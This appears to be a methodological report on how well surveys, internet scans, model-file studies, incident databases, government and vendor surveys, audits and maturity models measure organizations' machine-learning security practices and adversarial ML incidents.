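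### Twenty-four reported incidents

Grosse and colleagues asked survey respondents, "Did you already experience a circumvention of your AI based workflows, products or systems?" The question didn't define "circumvention" or set a time period. "Your" could refer to the respondent's own project or to the whole company, and "experience" may or may not include incidents that colleagues dealt with. The researchers asked the 24 respondents (17.3 percent) who said yes to describe the most severe case.

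| Description | Respondents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 | Job seekers spamming a recruitment system; image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles |
| Poisoning | 2 | Sabotage by data labelers; retraining that made systems give false outputs |
| Data breach | 6 | Incorrect data access |
| Attack unrelated to ML | 4 | Cryptocurrency mining on the company's computers; a botnet |
| Unclear | 9 | No text; "no details" |

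Only five of the 139 respondents, or 3.6 percent, described AML. If the respondents were a random sample, the 95 percent interval would be about 1.5 to 8 percent. But the choice of what to count affects the result more than chance does. Excluding the two errors in autonomous vehicles, which may have been unintended, lowers the share to 2.2 percent. Keeping those two and adding all nine unclear cases, which could have been AML, raises it to 10 percent. The researchers assume that the six data breaches had nothing to do with ML but say they can't be sure. Adding those as well gives 14 percent.

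The 24 respondents reported at least 70 circumventions in total, at least 40 of them from eight people who each reported more than four. The researchers have descriptions of at most 24 of these circumventions. Someone whose company had suffered both a costly break-in and a minor evasion attack would have described the break-in, so the survey probably missed some AML incidents even among the people who said yes.

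Respondents described more cases later in the questionnaire, when they explained why they considered an attack relevant. One wrote that users had tested which comments set off the company's abuse and spam filters, then shared what they learned to help others get past them. This is evasion, although the respondent mentioned it under membership inference. Another had seen poisoning and evasion in a penetration test, an attack that a company commissions to find its own weaknesses. A third described something like poisoning that turned out to be caused by a badly configured filter.

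Respondents answered the incident question before reading any descriptions of the attacks. Those descriptions may later have helped them recognize what they had seen. Moving the question to the end might bring out more genuine cases, but it might also encourage people to reinterpret ordinary faults as attacks.

The question set no time period, so the 17.3 percent is not a yearly rate. If respondents were thinking back over four years on average, and the risk was the same each year, it would correspond to about 4.6 percent a year. The next question asked people to estimate their risk of an attack over the following 12 months, and 17.2 percent called it high or very high. The two percentages measure different things, past incidents and opinions about future risk, so their similarity does not mean they confirm each other.

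### Noticing, remembering and telling

Companies can only report attacks that they notice. The interviewees in Mink and colleagues' study didn't monitor their models for AML attacks, but some tracked general performance or relied on clients to complain about errors. Either could reveal a poisoning attack that makes the model much worse, but probably not an evasion attack that needs only one altered input.

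In their 2024 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked respondents how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The average answer was 50, with a quarter of the answers below about 25 and a quarter above about 75. The researchers compare this to a normal distribution, but picking numbers at random would also produce these figures. The spread could reflect real differences between companies, but answers to three other questions, on the secrecy of the model's inputs, the predictability of its accuracy and the ease of judging data quality, had the same pattern, which makes noise more likely. The researchers dropped all four questions from the analysis.

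If respondents can't tell whether they would notice an attack, their estimates of the risk aren't very reliable. In the 2022 survey, about half of respondents rated their risk over the next 12 months as low or very low. Grosse and colleagues take this as a sign that exposure might not be very high, but people who don't detect attacks would give the same answer.

Grosse and colleagues asked the incident question again in their 2024 survey, but they don't report how many people said yes. They suggest that the low number of known incidents may partly reflect how little access outsiders have. About a quarter of their respondents gave third parties no access to the training data, the model, its inputs or its outputs. This explanation is plausible, but poor detection could also contribute, and the survey can't separate the two without a usable measure of detection. The researchers also say that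 real threat levels may be higher, because respondents could only report the channels they knew about.

Attacks can also take time to discover. An attacker may plant a backdoor while a company is collecting data, but its effect only appears once the model is in use and someone presents the trigger. If attacks were spread evenly over the year and companies discovered each one after three months, a survey about the past 12 months would miss a quarter of them, even if every respondent had a perfect memory. With a delay of six weeks, it would miss about 12 percent.

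People forget incidents, especially those that did little damage. They also tend to remember events as more recent than they were, an error that survey researchers call telescoping. If a questionnaire covers the past year, telescoping can add older incidents while forgetting removes recent ones, and the two errors may not cancel out. Mink and colleagues list recall among the limitations of their interviews.

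Some practitioners remember an incident but can't talk about it. An anonymous questionnaire helps, but employees may still be bound by contracts or worry that a detailed description would identify their company. The person who declined the 2022 survey over confidentiality left no data, and some of the nine unclear replies may come from people who were willing to tick "yes" but not to give details. Public reports have a similar gap. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) combined earlier reports with newly collected cases, but their database contained only 32 AI security incidents. They write that published incidents leave out crucial information about the company and its application.

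Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent or employer look good. It should lead people to exaggerate their defenses and play down attacks, so an admission of having no defense is usually more believable than a claim to have a good one. This makes the Microsoft study's finding more believable, since most organizations in it admitted that they did not secure their ML systems. But respondents could also have the opposite incentive, because an organization that wants better tools from Microsoft has a reason to stress how badly it needs them.

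Mink and colleagues assured interviewees that nobody would judge their answers. Several may not have needed the reassurance, because they thought security was another team's job and could admit to having no defense without embarrassment.

### From attacks to reported attacks

These steps can be written as a product:

reported rate = true incidence × detection × recognition × disclosure.

True incidence is the share of respondents whose systems have been attacked. Detection is the share of these cases that anyone at the company noticed. Recognition is the share of noticed cases in which the respondent heard about the attack and understood that it was AML. Disclosure is the share of recognized cases that the respondent reported. The following invented values all produce the 3.6 percent from the 2022 survey.

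| True incidence | Detection | Recognition | Disclosure | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.6% |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 3.6% |
| 30% | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 3.6% |

The survey can't show which row is closest to the truth. In the last row, companies miss four out of five attacks, which is plausible if hardly any of them monitor their models. That doesn't make 30 percent a good estimate, because the low detection rate is also an assumption.

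None of the three factors can be greater than 1, so if all five reports of AML were correct, the true rate among these respondents would be at least 3.6 percent. The survey gives no upper limit for that rate, so it can show that attacks happen but not that they are rare.

False reports weaken even the minimum. Let I be the true incidence, s the product of detection, recognition and disclosure, and f the share of people without an attack who report one anyway. Then

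reported rate = I × s + (1 − I) × f.

For 1.4 percent of respondents, the evasion they reported may have been ordinary error. If f equals that share, the true incidence in the three rows falls to about 3, 6 and 21 percent. False reports matter most when attacks are rare, because many more people have not been attacked and could make one.

Trends in reported rates are just as ambiguous. Suppose the last row describes one year, and over the next few years better monitoring doubles detection to 0.4 while true incidence falls from 30 to 20 percent. The reported rate would rise by a third, from 3.6 to 4.8 percent, even though true incidence had fallen by a third.

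Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. In the 2022 survey, respondents who reported more circumventions also reported more kinds of protective measure (p = 0.012), and Grosse and colleagues conclude that the number of measures depends on exposure. Companies may well invest in security after an attack, but the listed measures included security testing and incident response, which help companies notice attacks. The companies that reported the most attacks could therefore be those that put the most effort into detecting them.

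### Self-reports compared with logs

Other security researchers have checked people's answers against records of what they did. Their studies cover ordinary computer users, but the results give some idea of which answers to trust.

Wash and colleagues (2017), in *Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?*, collected data from the computers of 122 people for six weeks and compared it with their survey answers. Only a few behaviors showed any correlation, mostly ones that require a specific, regular action from the user. The researchers' explanation is that security is almost never people's goal at a computer, so they don't pay enough attention to much of their own behavior to report it.

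Redmiles, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Asking for a Friend*, got a more encouraging result for software updates. They compared measurements of how quickly people installed certain updates with the answers of about 2,000 survey respondents, who saw the messages that had announced those updates. The answers mostly varied systematically with the measurements, except when respondents had to notice and react to small details in a message.

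The two results are compatible. Installing an update is a definite action that the computer prompts users to take, so it is one of the easier behaviors to report. Egelman, Harbach and Peer (2016), in *Behavior Ever Follows Intention?*, likewise found that people who scored higher on questions about updating were more likely to have applied updates. But a correlation doesn't show that the reported levels are accurate. If everyone claimed to update twice as fast as they did, researchers could still rank people correctly, but every figure would be wrong.

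Logs also have limitations. In *Replication*, Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017) repeated an earlier test of how well people recognize phishing emails. They reproduced the earlier results but found no link between test performance and malicious software, files or web addresses on participants' computers. The test may not predict real-life behavior, or the logs may measure that behavior poorly, since what appears in them also depends on luck and on how many attacks a person receives. The replication examined task performance rather than self-reports, so it doesn't settle how far to trust the findings of Wash and colleagues.

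Practitioners know more about technology than most computer users and build models for a living, so their answers about regular, concrete tasks, such as retraining a model every month, may be quite accurate. Questions about security are harder to answer because security is often a side issue for them too, and because researchers ask about a whole company instead of the practitioner's own laptop. None of the seven practitioner studies compared its answers with company logs, and outside checks such as scans and audits cover only some of the same practices.

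### Beliefs, reasons and obstacles

For some topics, asking people is the best method available. Researchers can learn from a log that a company doesn't test its models against attacks, but not whether its data scientists have never heard of such tests, consider them pointless or have no time for them. Each explanation would call for a different remedy.

The free-text answers to the 2022 survey show how practitioners think about risk, even if some respondents are wrong about their own systems. Those who dismissed poisoning most often argued (14 times) that outsiders had no access to their data. Three who dismissed model stealing said they replaced their models so often that a stolen copy would soon be worthless. Researchers still have to interpret such answers. Two coders tagged the replies independently, and their agreement ranged from 0.53 to 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement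 and 1 is perfect agreement.

The interviewees in the study by Mink and colleagues said that short deadlines, the cost of specialists and the loss of accuracy from some defenses kept them from defending their models. One who worked on financial models said that a bank would not accept less accurate predictions because it would lose money. Beliefs about obstacles can affect what practitioners do even when they are false. Many interviewees said that they would look for a ready-made defense in the software they already used, but none of them knew of one, although free libraries for this purpose exist.

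People can be wrong about their own reasons too, and they are often poor at predicting what they would do in a situation they haven't faced. A data scientist who blames deadlines for the lack of a defense might not add one even with an extra month. To find out, a company could give some teams the extra month and compare what they build with what the other teams build.

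## Observed practice, random-sample surveys and audits

Some security lapses are visible from outside a company, so researchers can count them without asking anyone. One example is a language model server that answers requests from any computer on the internet.

### Exposed model servers

Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own computer or a rented server, has no built-in login. By default it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. But the standard instructions for installing it with Docker, a tool for running packaged software, open it to outside connections, and many tutorials do the same. Unless a firewall blocks them, strangers can then use the owner's computing power and copy or delete the models.

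Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, looked for publicly reachable Ollama servers every day from February 2025 to February 2026. They tried Ollama's default port at every public IPv4 address and counted an address if it replied as Ollama would. They found 16,059 addresses on the last day and 152,137 over the whole year. Of the total for the year, 26 percent appeared on only one day.

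A scan on a single day mostly finds long-running servers. Addresses seen on only one day are a quarter of all addresses but less than 1 percent of the 4.8 million daily sightings. Scanning on a single day also affects who seems to be responsible for the servers, because the names of 27 percent of the one-day addresses pointed to a very large cloud provider, such as Amazon or Google, compared with 5 percent of the addresses seen on more than 180 days.

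Other counts differ widely. Xu and colleagues cite a count of over 175,000 from SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) counts 320,012, but it covers several programs besides Ollama. Censys' *Ollama Drama* counts only about 10,600, because Censys removed suspected honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to observe attackers. Censys had noticed that over 70 percent of the Amazon machines in its results offered 49 or more services each, while no machine at Hetzner, another hosting company, offered more than 26.

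Even a perfect count of servers would reveal little about practice inside companies, mainly because researchers usually can't tell who owns them. A student's abandoned experiment looks much like a company's forgotten test server. In the study by Xu and colleagues, 57 percent of the addresses had no registered name. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* found no valid domain for more than 210,000 of its servers, and it names university networks and hobbyists among the likely owners.

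Scans also miss protected servers, so they can't show what share of all servers is exposed. The daily number of exposed Ollama servers rose by 53 percent over the year, but if the use of Ollama doubled in that time, the exposed share would have fallen. Low counts are also hard to interpret. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) reports few exposed language model tools on routers and similar devices, but warns that such devices rarely run these tools.

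Even if researchers could identify the owner of every exposed server, a list of those owners would include most large, careful companies and miss most small, careless ones. A company with 500 servers that exposes each with a probability of 0.5 percent has a 92 percent chance of appearing in the scan at least once (1 − 0.995^500), while a company with five servers that exposes each with a probability of 5 percent has a 23 percent chance (1 − 0.95^5). The list would also not show whether a company checks its training data or tests its models against evasion.

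Repeated scans are much better at showing change, as long as researchers follow the same addresses. Xu and colleagues found that the share of addresses running a version older than the fix for an authentication bypass flaw fell from 61 to 41 percent in two months, mostly because old addresses disappeared and new ones appeared with newer software. Across the five flaws they studied, at most 2.9 percent of the addresses with an old version later had a fixed one. The true share of updates could be higher, because some owners may have updated and moved to a new address at the same time. A survey with new respondents each year can mislead in the same way, because the average can improve without any company changing what it does.

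### Unsafe files on model hubs

Many companies download models that others have trained, often from Hugging Face, the largest public collection. Some of these models are stored in Python's pickle format, which can contain hidden commands. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) covers several formats with this weakness, along with safetensors, a safer alternative.

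*DITTO* (2026) examines recent, popular repositories on Hugging Face and identifies 10,125 models that probably use pickle. Hugging Face's scanner had a valid result for 8,859 of them, rating 5,840 "safe" (66 percent), 2,998 "caution" (34 percent) and 21 "unsafe" (0.2 percent).

These results don't establish that a third of models are risky or that almost none are, although they could be cited for either claim. A "caution" label doesn't mean that a file is malicious, and a "safe" label means only that the scanner found nothing wrong. The sample also consists of popular repositories, so it would miss a malicious model that an attacker uploaded under an obscure name and sent to one company.

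*PickleBall* (2025) tracks repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month over time. Pickle models were still common, and their monthly downloads were rising. But downloads of everything on the site may have been rising too, and a download count doesn't distinguish 1,000 companies from one company whose software fetches the model 1,000 times. Publishers who switch to safetensors often leave the old pickle file in place, so a repository can contain a pickle file that hardly anyone opens.

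These studies establish that companies have many opportunities to load an unsafe file, but they can't show whether a bank that downloads one opens it in an isolated environment. Researchers could ask practitioners about that.

### Incident collections

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, compiled mostly from news reports. Many entries are accidents or misuse rather than attacks on a model. MITRE ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, focuses more on ML security. It catalogs techniques that attackers use against AI systems and illustrates them with case studies, though some of these are demonstrations by researchers rather than real attacks.

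Both collections can prove that a type of attack is possible, and a detailed case can show how an attacker got in. Neither has a denominator, because nobody knows how many AI systems were in use or how many were attacked. If the number of published incidents doubles while the number of systems triples, the rate per system falls by a third. More press attention could also double the count without any increase in attacks.

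The collections are highly selective, since a case has to be discovered, become public and catch an editor's attention. Cases involving famous products are more likely to become public and be noticed by an editor. Tay, the Microsoft chatbot, appears in both collections, so adding their totals would count it twice.

In principle, the overlap between two collections can be used to estimate how many cases are missing from both. If one contains 40 attacks, the other 30, and 20 are in both, the second contains half of the attacks in the first. If it also contains half of all attacks, there were 60 in total (40 × 30/20), 10 of which are in neither collection. But this only works if the cases were collected independently. Two collections that rely on the same newspapers will overlap too much, which makes the estimate too low, and attacks that companies keep secret have no chance of appearing in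 either.

### Government surveys

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked a random sample of businesses a question about AI security, which none of the practitioner studies did. For DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the research company Ipsos drew businesses at random from a commercial database and interviewed 2,112 of them between August and December 2025, nearly all by phone. Interviewers called each number at least seven times unless they got a result sooner, and asked for the person most responsible for cyber security.

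Ipsos deliberately interviewed more large businesses than a simple random draw would, then used weights to correct for this. Businesses with at least 250 employees made up 7 percent of the interviews but 1 percent of the weighted results. DSIT gives a margin of error of 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points for questions put to all businesses.

The AI questions were new. Twenty-one percent of businesses had adopted some AI tools, 4 percent were adopting them and 6 percent were considering it. Of these three groups combined, 24 percent had security practices to manage the risks of AI, 38 percent planned to introduce some within a year and 31 percent had no such plans.

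About 7 percent of all businesses have AI security practices (24 percent of 31 percent), not a quarter. The share among businesses that already use AI is unclear, because the 24 percent also covers those that were only considering it. That share is at most 35 percent (7.4/21), which would be reached only if every business with such practices already used AI.

This survey reduces the problem of recruitment channels, because a business didn't have to belong to a Slack community or attend a conference to get a call. But only 7 percent of the businesses that Ipsos tried to contact took part, or 13 percent after adjusting for unusable numbers and ineligible businesses. DSIT notes that a low response rate only creates the potential for bias, and that businesses with serious incidents may be less willing to answer. The selection-ratio correction would lower the 24 percent figure to 14 percent if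 businesses with AI security practices were twice as likely to take part as the others, and raise it to 39 percent if they were half as likely.

The survey also covers a different population from the practitioner studies. Four fifths of the businesses it represents have fewer than ten employees, and many of the AI users probably just subscribe to a chatbot. For them, a rule against pasting customer data into ChatGPT could count as a security practice. Of the 155 large businesses in the sample, 45 percent (about 70) had adopted AI, and the results don't show how many of them build models.

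Randomly selected respondents can still give inaccurate answers. In businesses with fewer than ten employees, only 3 percent of respondents had a specific IT role. Answers can also depend heavily on wording, as the survey's questions on Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic security, show. Twenty-four percent of businesses reported technical controls in all five areas that the certificate covers, but only 5 percent said they adhered to the standard and 2 percent to Cyber Essentials Plus, which includes an outside technical assessment. DSIT suggests that some businesses meet the standard without seeking certification. Others may overestimate their controls, and the survey can't distinguish between these two groups.

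### The earlier survey of AI users

DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) has more detail on AI but a weaker sample. IFF Research called 10,924 businesses in early 2024 and interviewed 350 of them, about 3 percent. It aimed for 50 interviews in each of seven industry groups and only accepted businesses that used AI or planned to. DSIT did not weight the results because the sample was so small, and it states that they are not representative of the business population.

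Of the 239 businesses that already used AI, 40 percent said they had security practices specifically for it, 47 percent had none and 13 percent didn't know. The interviewers asked businesses that had or planned such practices to describe them. Twenty-nine percent couldn't, and the most common answer, at 27 percent, was "firewalls for AI". An ordinary firewall doesn't protect against poisoned training data, so reporting such practices is poor evidence that a business has a defense against adversarial machine learning attacks.

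The survey asked businesses about breaches through AI only if they had outsourced their AI development. About 35 had, and 4 percent of those, or one or two companies, reported a breach.

DSIT compared some answers with its 2023 breaches survey, which asked similar questions of businesses in general. In the AI survey, 33 percent of businesses had carried out penetration testing, compared with 11 percent in the breaches survey. For risk assessments, the figures were 59 and 29 percent. The businesses in the AI survey were clearly more security-minded than British businesses as a whole, probably because more of them were large and they came from selected industries.

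For this reason, the two surveys don't show that AI security got worse between 2024 and 2025, although the share of businesses with specific practices appears to fall from 40 to 24 percent. The later figure includes businesses that were only considering AI, gives small businesses their full weight and comes from a differently worded question. The share of the sample that had or intended to have such practices rose from 43 to 62 percent, but these figures aren't comparable either, because businesses that used AI without such practices weren't asked about their plans in 2024.

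A survey that follows the same organizations avoids some of these problems. For five years, DSIT ran the Cyber Security Longitudinal Survey of medium and large businesses and richer charities, but it covered cyber security in general.

Summaries can also change what a percentage means. In the AI survey, 14 percent of the businesses that neither had nor planned AI security practices gave as their reason that they had not considered the matter or didn't know enough about it. IFF Research's *AI cyber security project showcase* (2025) reported this as "14% of businesses had not considered cybersecurity for AI". The 14 percent came from a group of about 140 businesses, so it represents about 20 businesses, or 6 percent of the 350 surveyed.

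### From breached companies to all companies

Companies that sell security products also publish surveys. One of the best known is IBM's yearly Cost of a Data Breach Report, for which the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, does the fieldwork. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), the latest edition draws on interviews covering 602 breached organizations in 16 countries.

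In IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026), its British press release, IBM writes that "more than 20% of organisations" reported a breach targeting AI models or applications. If the base is the whole panel, this means at least 121 of 602 breached organizations. To turn it into a share of all organizations, one has to multiply:

share of all organizations = share among breached organizations × share of organizations with a breach.

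If 10 percent of organizations had a breach of this kind in a year, 20 percent of breached organizations would be 2 percent of all organizations. The actual breach rate can't be estimated from the report, because it includes only organizations that had one.

DSIT's survey is a poor source for the missing number because it covers quite different events from IBM's report. In the survey, 43 percent of businesses had identified a breach or attack in the past year, which would give a result of about 9 percent. But the 43 percent includes businesses whose defenses stopped the attempt, and most of the cases are phishing. The median perceived cost of a business's most disruptive case was £0, while the average breach in IBM's report cost $4.99 million.

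IBM used different denominators for a second figure in two press releases. The American release, *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), gives it as a share of malicious breaches, while the British release gives it as "more than one in four organisations globally". If 60 percent of the breaches were malicious and each breached organization had one breach, a quarter of malicious breaches would be 15 percent of the breached organizations. Most of these cases also fall outside ML security as defined here, because the attackers used AI, for instance to impersonate somebody, but didn't necessarily attack a model.

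In the 2026 report, 92 percent of companies with an AI-related incident lacked proper access controls for AI, according to *92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026). If there were 121 such companies, 92 percent is 111. This figure alone doesn't show that access controls prevent incidents, since they might be just as rare among companies that had no incident. ASIS's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that 40 percent of organizations used access controls on AI models, which suggests that the controls were more common among companies without an incident. But a company that has just had an incident is also more likely to describe its controls as inadequate.

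The previous year's figures also include a percentage of a small subgroup. IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025) reports that 97 percent of the affected organizations lacked proper access controls. American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach* gives the full sample as 600 organizations, so about 78 reported such breaches and about 76 of those lacked the controls. IBM noted at the time that AI-related breaches were a small part of its sample.

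SecurityWeek's *Can You Trust Security Vendor Surveys?* calls such surveys essentially marketing tools, although some vendors it quotes argue that a commercial motive doesn't make the data wrong. IBM's panel can be useful for questions about breached companies. In its data on breaches that targeted AI, the most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins and badly configured cloud services, at 27 percent each. This is consistent with interviews in which many practitioners said ordinary security problems were more pressing than attacks on the model itself.

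### Audits and compelled disclosure

An auditor can examine systems that a scan cannot detect and an employee might describe wrongly. One large property company told DSIT's interviewers that it requires Cyber Essentials Plus from new suppliers because trained auditors test the suppliers' systems on site. However, companies that expect to fail can avoid certification as long as it is voluntary. A law can make certification mandatory for the companies it covers.

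In 2026 the European Commission requested information from AI developers about their security practices. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission request this from companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, and requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable of these models. The rules for general-purpose models do not cover a hospital that trains a small model on its own scans. The Commission can fine developers for incorrect or misleading answers, which gives them a reason to be accurate that no voluntary survey provides. They also have a reason to answer only what the Commission asked. The Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, so outsiders will probably not see full replies.

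Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of frontier developers from 2028. These companies are missing from the practitioner studies, so even a short public summary of each audit would add new information. If the detailed findings stay with the company and the state, researchers will learn little more than that an audit took place. Either way, the results will cover only a handful of companies and can't be generalized to the thousands that use their models.

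An audit's value also depends on what the auditor tests. An auditor can fairly easily check that a company has a written procedure for testing its models, but must attempt an attack to find out whether the procedure stops it.

A government could combine audits with a random-sample survey to correct self-reports. Suppose that 24 percent of businesses say they have AI security practices. Auditors visit 50 of these businesses, chosen at random, and confirm the practices at 30 of them (60 percent). They also visit 50 businesses that said no and find such practices at five (10 percent). The corrected share is then

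0.24 × 0.6 + 0.76 × 0.1 = 0.22.

The total has hardly changed, but a third of the businesses now counted as having practices had answered no. A sample of only 100 audits would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The businesses would also have to give the auditors access.

The table compares these sources with the practitioner studies on four questions about ML security practices.

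| Source | How common? | Why? | How effective? | How does it change over time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioner interviews | Only whether something exists | Best source, in practitioners' own words | Opinions only | Not without repeat interviews |
| Practitioner questionnaires | Shares of volunteers, with unknown bias | Some free-text answers | Opinions only | Only with the same questions and recruitment |
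| Internet scans | Number of exposed servers, but no share of companies | No | Reveal one kind of failure | Good, if they follow the same servers |
| Studies of model files | Shares of public files | Little | Only what a scanner detects | Good for public files |
| Incident collections | No rate, because there is no denominator | Sometimes how an attack worked | Show defenses that failed, rarely ones that held | Poor, since counts also depend on publicity |
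| Government surveys | Best available shares, but self-reported | A few short answers | No | Good, if questions and population stay the same |
| Vendor surveys | Shares of breached companies in IBM's case | Reported causes of breaches | Weak comparisons | Uncertain, since the panel may change |
| Audits and compelled disclosure | Reliable for the companies covered | Some, from documents and staff | Best source, if auditors attempt attacks | Good, if repeated and published |

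## From survey answers to claims about industry maturity

ML security maturity is how far an organization's ML security practices are established, repeatable and effective. The practitioner studies mostly measured something narrower, such as awareness, concern or whether a defense existed. A company can know about an attack and do nothing about it, and a defense that one engineer built last month may be neither repeatable nor effective. Several security organizations have designed instruments to measure maturity more directly.

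### How maturity models work

The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) covers software security in general. Assessors have a list of activities, such as hiring outside penetration testers, and record which ones a company does. *Infiltrating Security into Development* (Weir, Migues and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 322 assessments of 211 companies from between 2008 and 2020. The list had 121 activities at the time, sorted into three maturity levels. Each assessment took about a month of a consultant's time and included some 20 interviews with people who ran the security program and people who worked under it. Two of the paper's four authors were assessors, and confidentiality agreements prevent outsiders from checking the calculations.

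BSIMM participants must have a software security group and be willing to spend money and considerable effort on the assessment. The median participant had 800 developers. Of 107 participants whose names the researchers looked up, 55 were among the world's 2,000 largest public companies. Weir and colleagues write that they cannot justify extending their conclusions to other kinds of organizations. The latest edition, Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026), covers 111 organizations.

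According to Black Duck, every activity is on the list because several organizations do it. A high score therefore means that a company does many of the things other participants do, but it doesn't show whether those things work. Weir and colleagues suggest that the 12 most common activities are probably the most cost-effective, but popularity is weak evidence of that. One of the 12 is turning compliance rules into software requirements, which companies may do mainly because they have to.

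Other instruments focus on AI, such as the AI Maturity Assessment from OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities. The assessment has eight domains and three levels. According to Cyber Compliance Watch, one domain covers ethics, transparency and fairness, so a company's overall result isn't only about security. Organizations can fill in a short questionnaire or go through a detailed audit of the evidence, according to Tripwire. Two companies may therefore report the same level when only one of them has been audited.

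The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) rates a company's security program, not its individual AI systems, on five levels in each of twelve categories. A company can start with a 30-minute self-assessment and then look for evidence, such as logs and training records, that it meets the criteria for each level. It may also replace criteria with its own equivalents, which makes levels harder to compare between companies.

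The SANS Institute's *Self-Assessment Tool* takes about ten minutes and sorts organizations into five stages. Five of its 15 questions are about using AI to defend the company, for example to detect intrusions. The overall stage can't exceed the lowest of the three section scores by more than one, so a company that secures and governs its AI systems perfectly, but whose security team doesn't use AI, would reach stage 2 at best. The Cloud Security Alliance deliberately leaves the security team's use of AI out of its model, so the same company could reach the top level there.

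| Instrument | Scale | Who assesses | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSIMM | 121 activities in three levels (2020 edition) | Outside assessors, after about 20 interviews | Mostly large companies with a software security group |
| OWASP's AI Maturity Assessment | Three levels in eight domains | The organization itself or an auditor | Any organization that chooses to |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Five levels in twelve categories | The organization itself or an assessor | Any organization that chooses to |
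| SANS Institute | Five stages | The organization itself | Any organization that chooses to |
| Grosse and colleagues (2022) | Zero to seven measures | One respondent | Volunteers from online communities and personal contacts |

### Seven tick boxes

The SANS Institute tells organizations to rate themselves no higher than maturity stage 2 for anything they can describe but can't back up with a document, policy or metric. The 2022 questionnaire by Grosse and colleagues didn't ask for documents. Under the SANS rule, the answers therefore couldn't have placed any company above stage 2, even if its security was more mature.

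The closest thing to a maturity score in that survey is the number of protective measures respondents ticked, which averaged 2.9 out of seven. The options were documentation, guidelines, mitigations, fail-safe plans, a human in the loop, incident response and security testing. These are not equal steps towards maturity, and "mitigations" could even include most of the others, so the average does not show that industry is 42 percent of the way there.

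Suppose one company has documentation, guidelines, a fail-safe plan, an incident response plan and a person who reviews the model's outputs, so it scores five. Another company limits how often customers can query its model and tests every month whether they could still copy it. The second company scores two, for mitigations and security testing, yet it is probably better protected against model stealing. The count is also the same whether a measure covers one system or all of them.

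A high number of reported security measures can be a sign of danger. Respondents who thought an attack in the next 12 months was more likely also reported more measures (p = 0.013). A company with five measures and many attackers may be less safe than one with two measures and few attackers.

The word "maturity" causes further confusion. When Grosse and colleagues report that AI maturity predicts the number of measures, they mean that organizations with more experience of running models reported more measures. Citing this as "mature organizations are better protected" confuses experience of running models with general maturity, and the number of reported measures with actual protection.

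To assess how effective security measures are, researchers would have to link them to later outcomes. Weir and colleagues cite two studies of ordinary security in healthcare by Kwon and Johnson, one of which covered 2,386 organizations. Investments made before an incident were associated with fewer security failures than investments made in response to one. This is only a correlation, but unlike a count of measures, it concerns outcomes.

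### When having no defense makes sense

Some companies have no AML defenses because they don't need them. A defense is worth having if

a × r × L > c,

where a is the expected number of successful attacks per year without the defense, r is the share of these that it would prevent, L is the loss from each attack and c is the yearly cost of the defense, including any loss of accuracy.

Suppose an attack would cost a company $1 million, and a defense that prevents half of all attacks costs $20,000 a year. If the company can expect one successful attack every ten years, the defense saves $50,000 a year on average and is worth buying. If a second company runs its model on a closed network and can expect a successful attack only once in 1,000 years, the same defense saves it $500 a year. Both companies might tell an interviewer that they have no defense, but going without one is a mistake only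 for the first.

In the 2022 survey, eleven replies dismissed evasion because attackers couldn't access the model's input data. Seven dismissed model stealing because outsiders couldn't query the model, and nine dismissed membership inference because the training data wasn't sensitive. One respondent considered evasion unlikely because the company used multifactor login, role-based access, logging and encryption. These are ordinary security measures, so a researcher who asked only about defenses against adversarial machine learning might have recorded that company as undefended.

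Respondents can be wrong about who has access, for example when training data comes from public websites. A company may also be safe only by luck, if no one there has considered the attack. To distinguish a sound decision from an oversight, a survey would need to cover whether outsiders can reach the data and the model, and whether anyone at the company has assessed the risk.

The Cloud Security Alliance advises most organizations not to aim for level 5 in most categories, and considers level 3 a reasonable target for a small organization with low-risk uses of AI. A low average level across industry would therefore be a failure only if it were lower than the companies need.

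Unexposed companies also affect the percentages. Suppose 88 percent of companies have no defense, including 25 percent that have none because nobody could attack their models. Among the remaining companies, the undefended share is (88 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 84 percent. If half of all companies had no defense for this reason, the share would be 76 percent. Most of the remaining companies are undefended in both cases, but the number of companies with a problem falls from 88 in 100 to 63 or 38.

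### How one result hardened

Siva Kumar and colleagues use the best-known figure on industry's readiness to support three separate claims. In their table, 22 of 25 organizations answer no to the question "Do you secure your ML systems today", while in their text the same 22 lack the right tools and want guidance. Siva Kumar and colleagues also cite the table when they write that security engineers mostly can't detect or respond to attacks on ML systems. But a company could own good tools and not use them, or secure its systems with tools it considers inadequate, and the question in the table doesn't mention detection.

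The introduction's figure of 25 of 28 counts the three government organizations without a satisfactory answer as lacking the right tools. Leaving them out gives 22 of 25. The share of the 28 without the right tools could be anywhere from 79 percent, if all three had them, to 89 percent, if none did, and the introduction reports the top of this range as the result. The sample had only four government organizations, so the 22 of 25 includes just one of them and is nearly useless as evidence about government.

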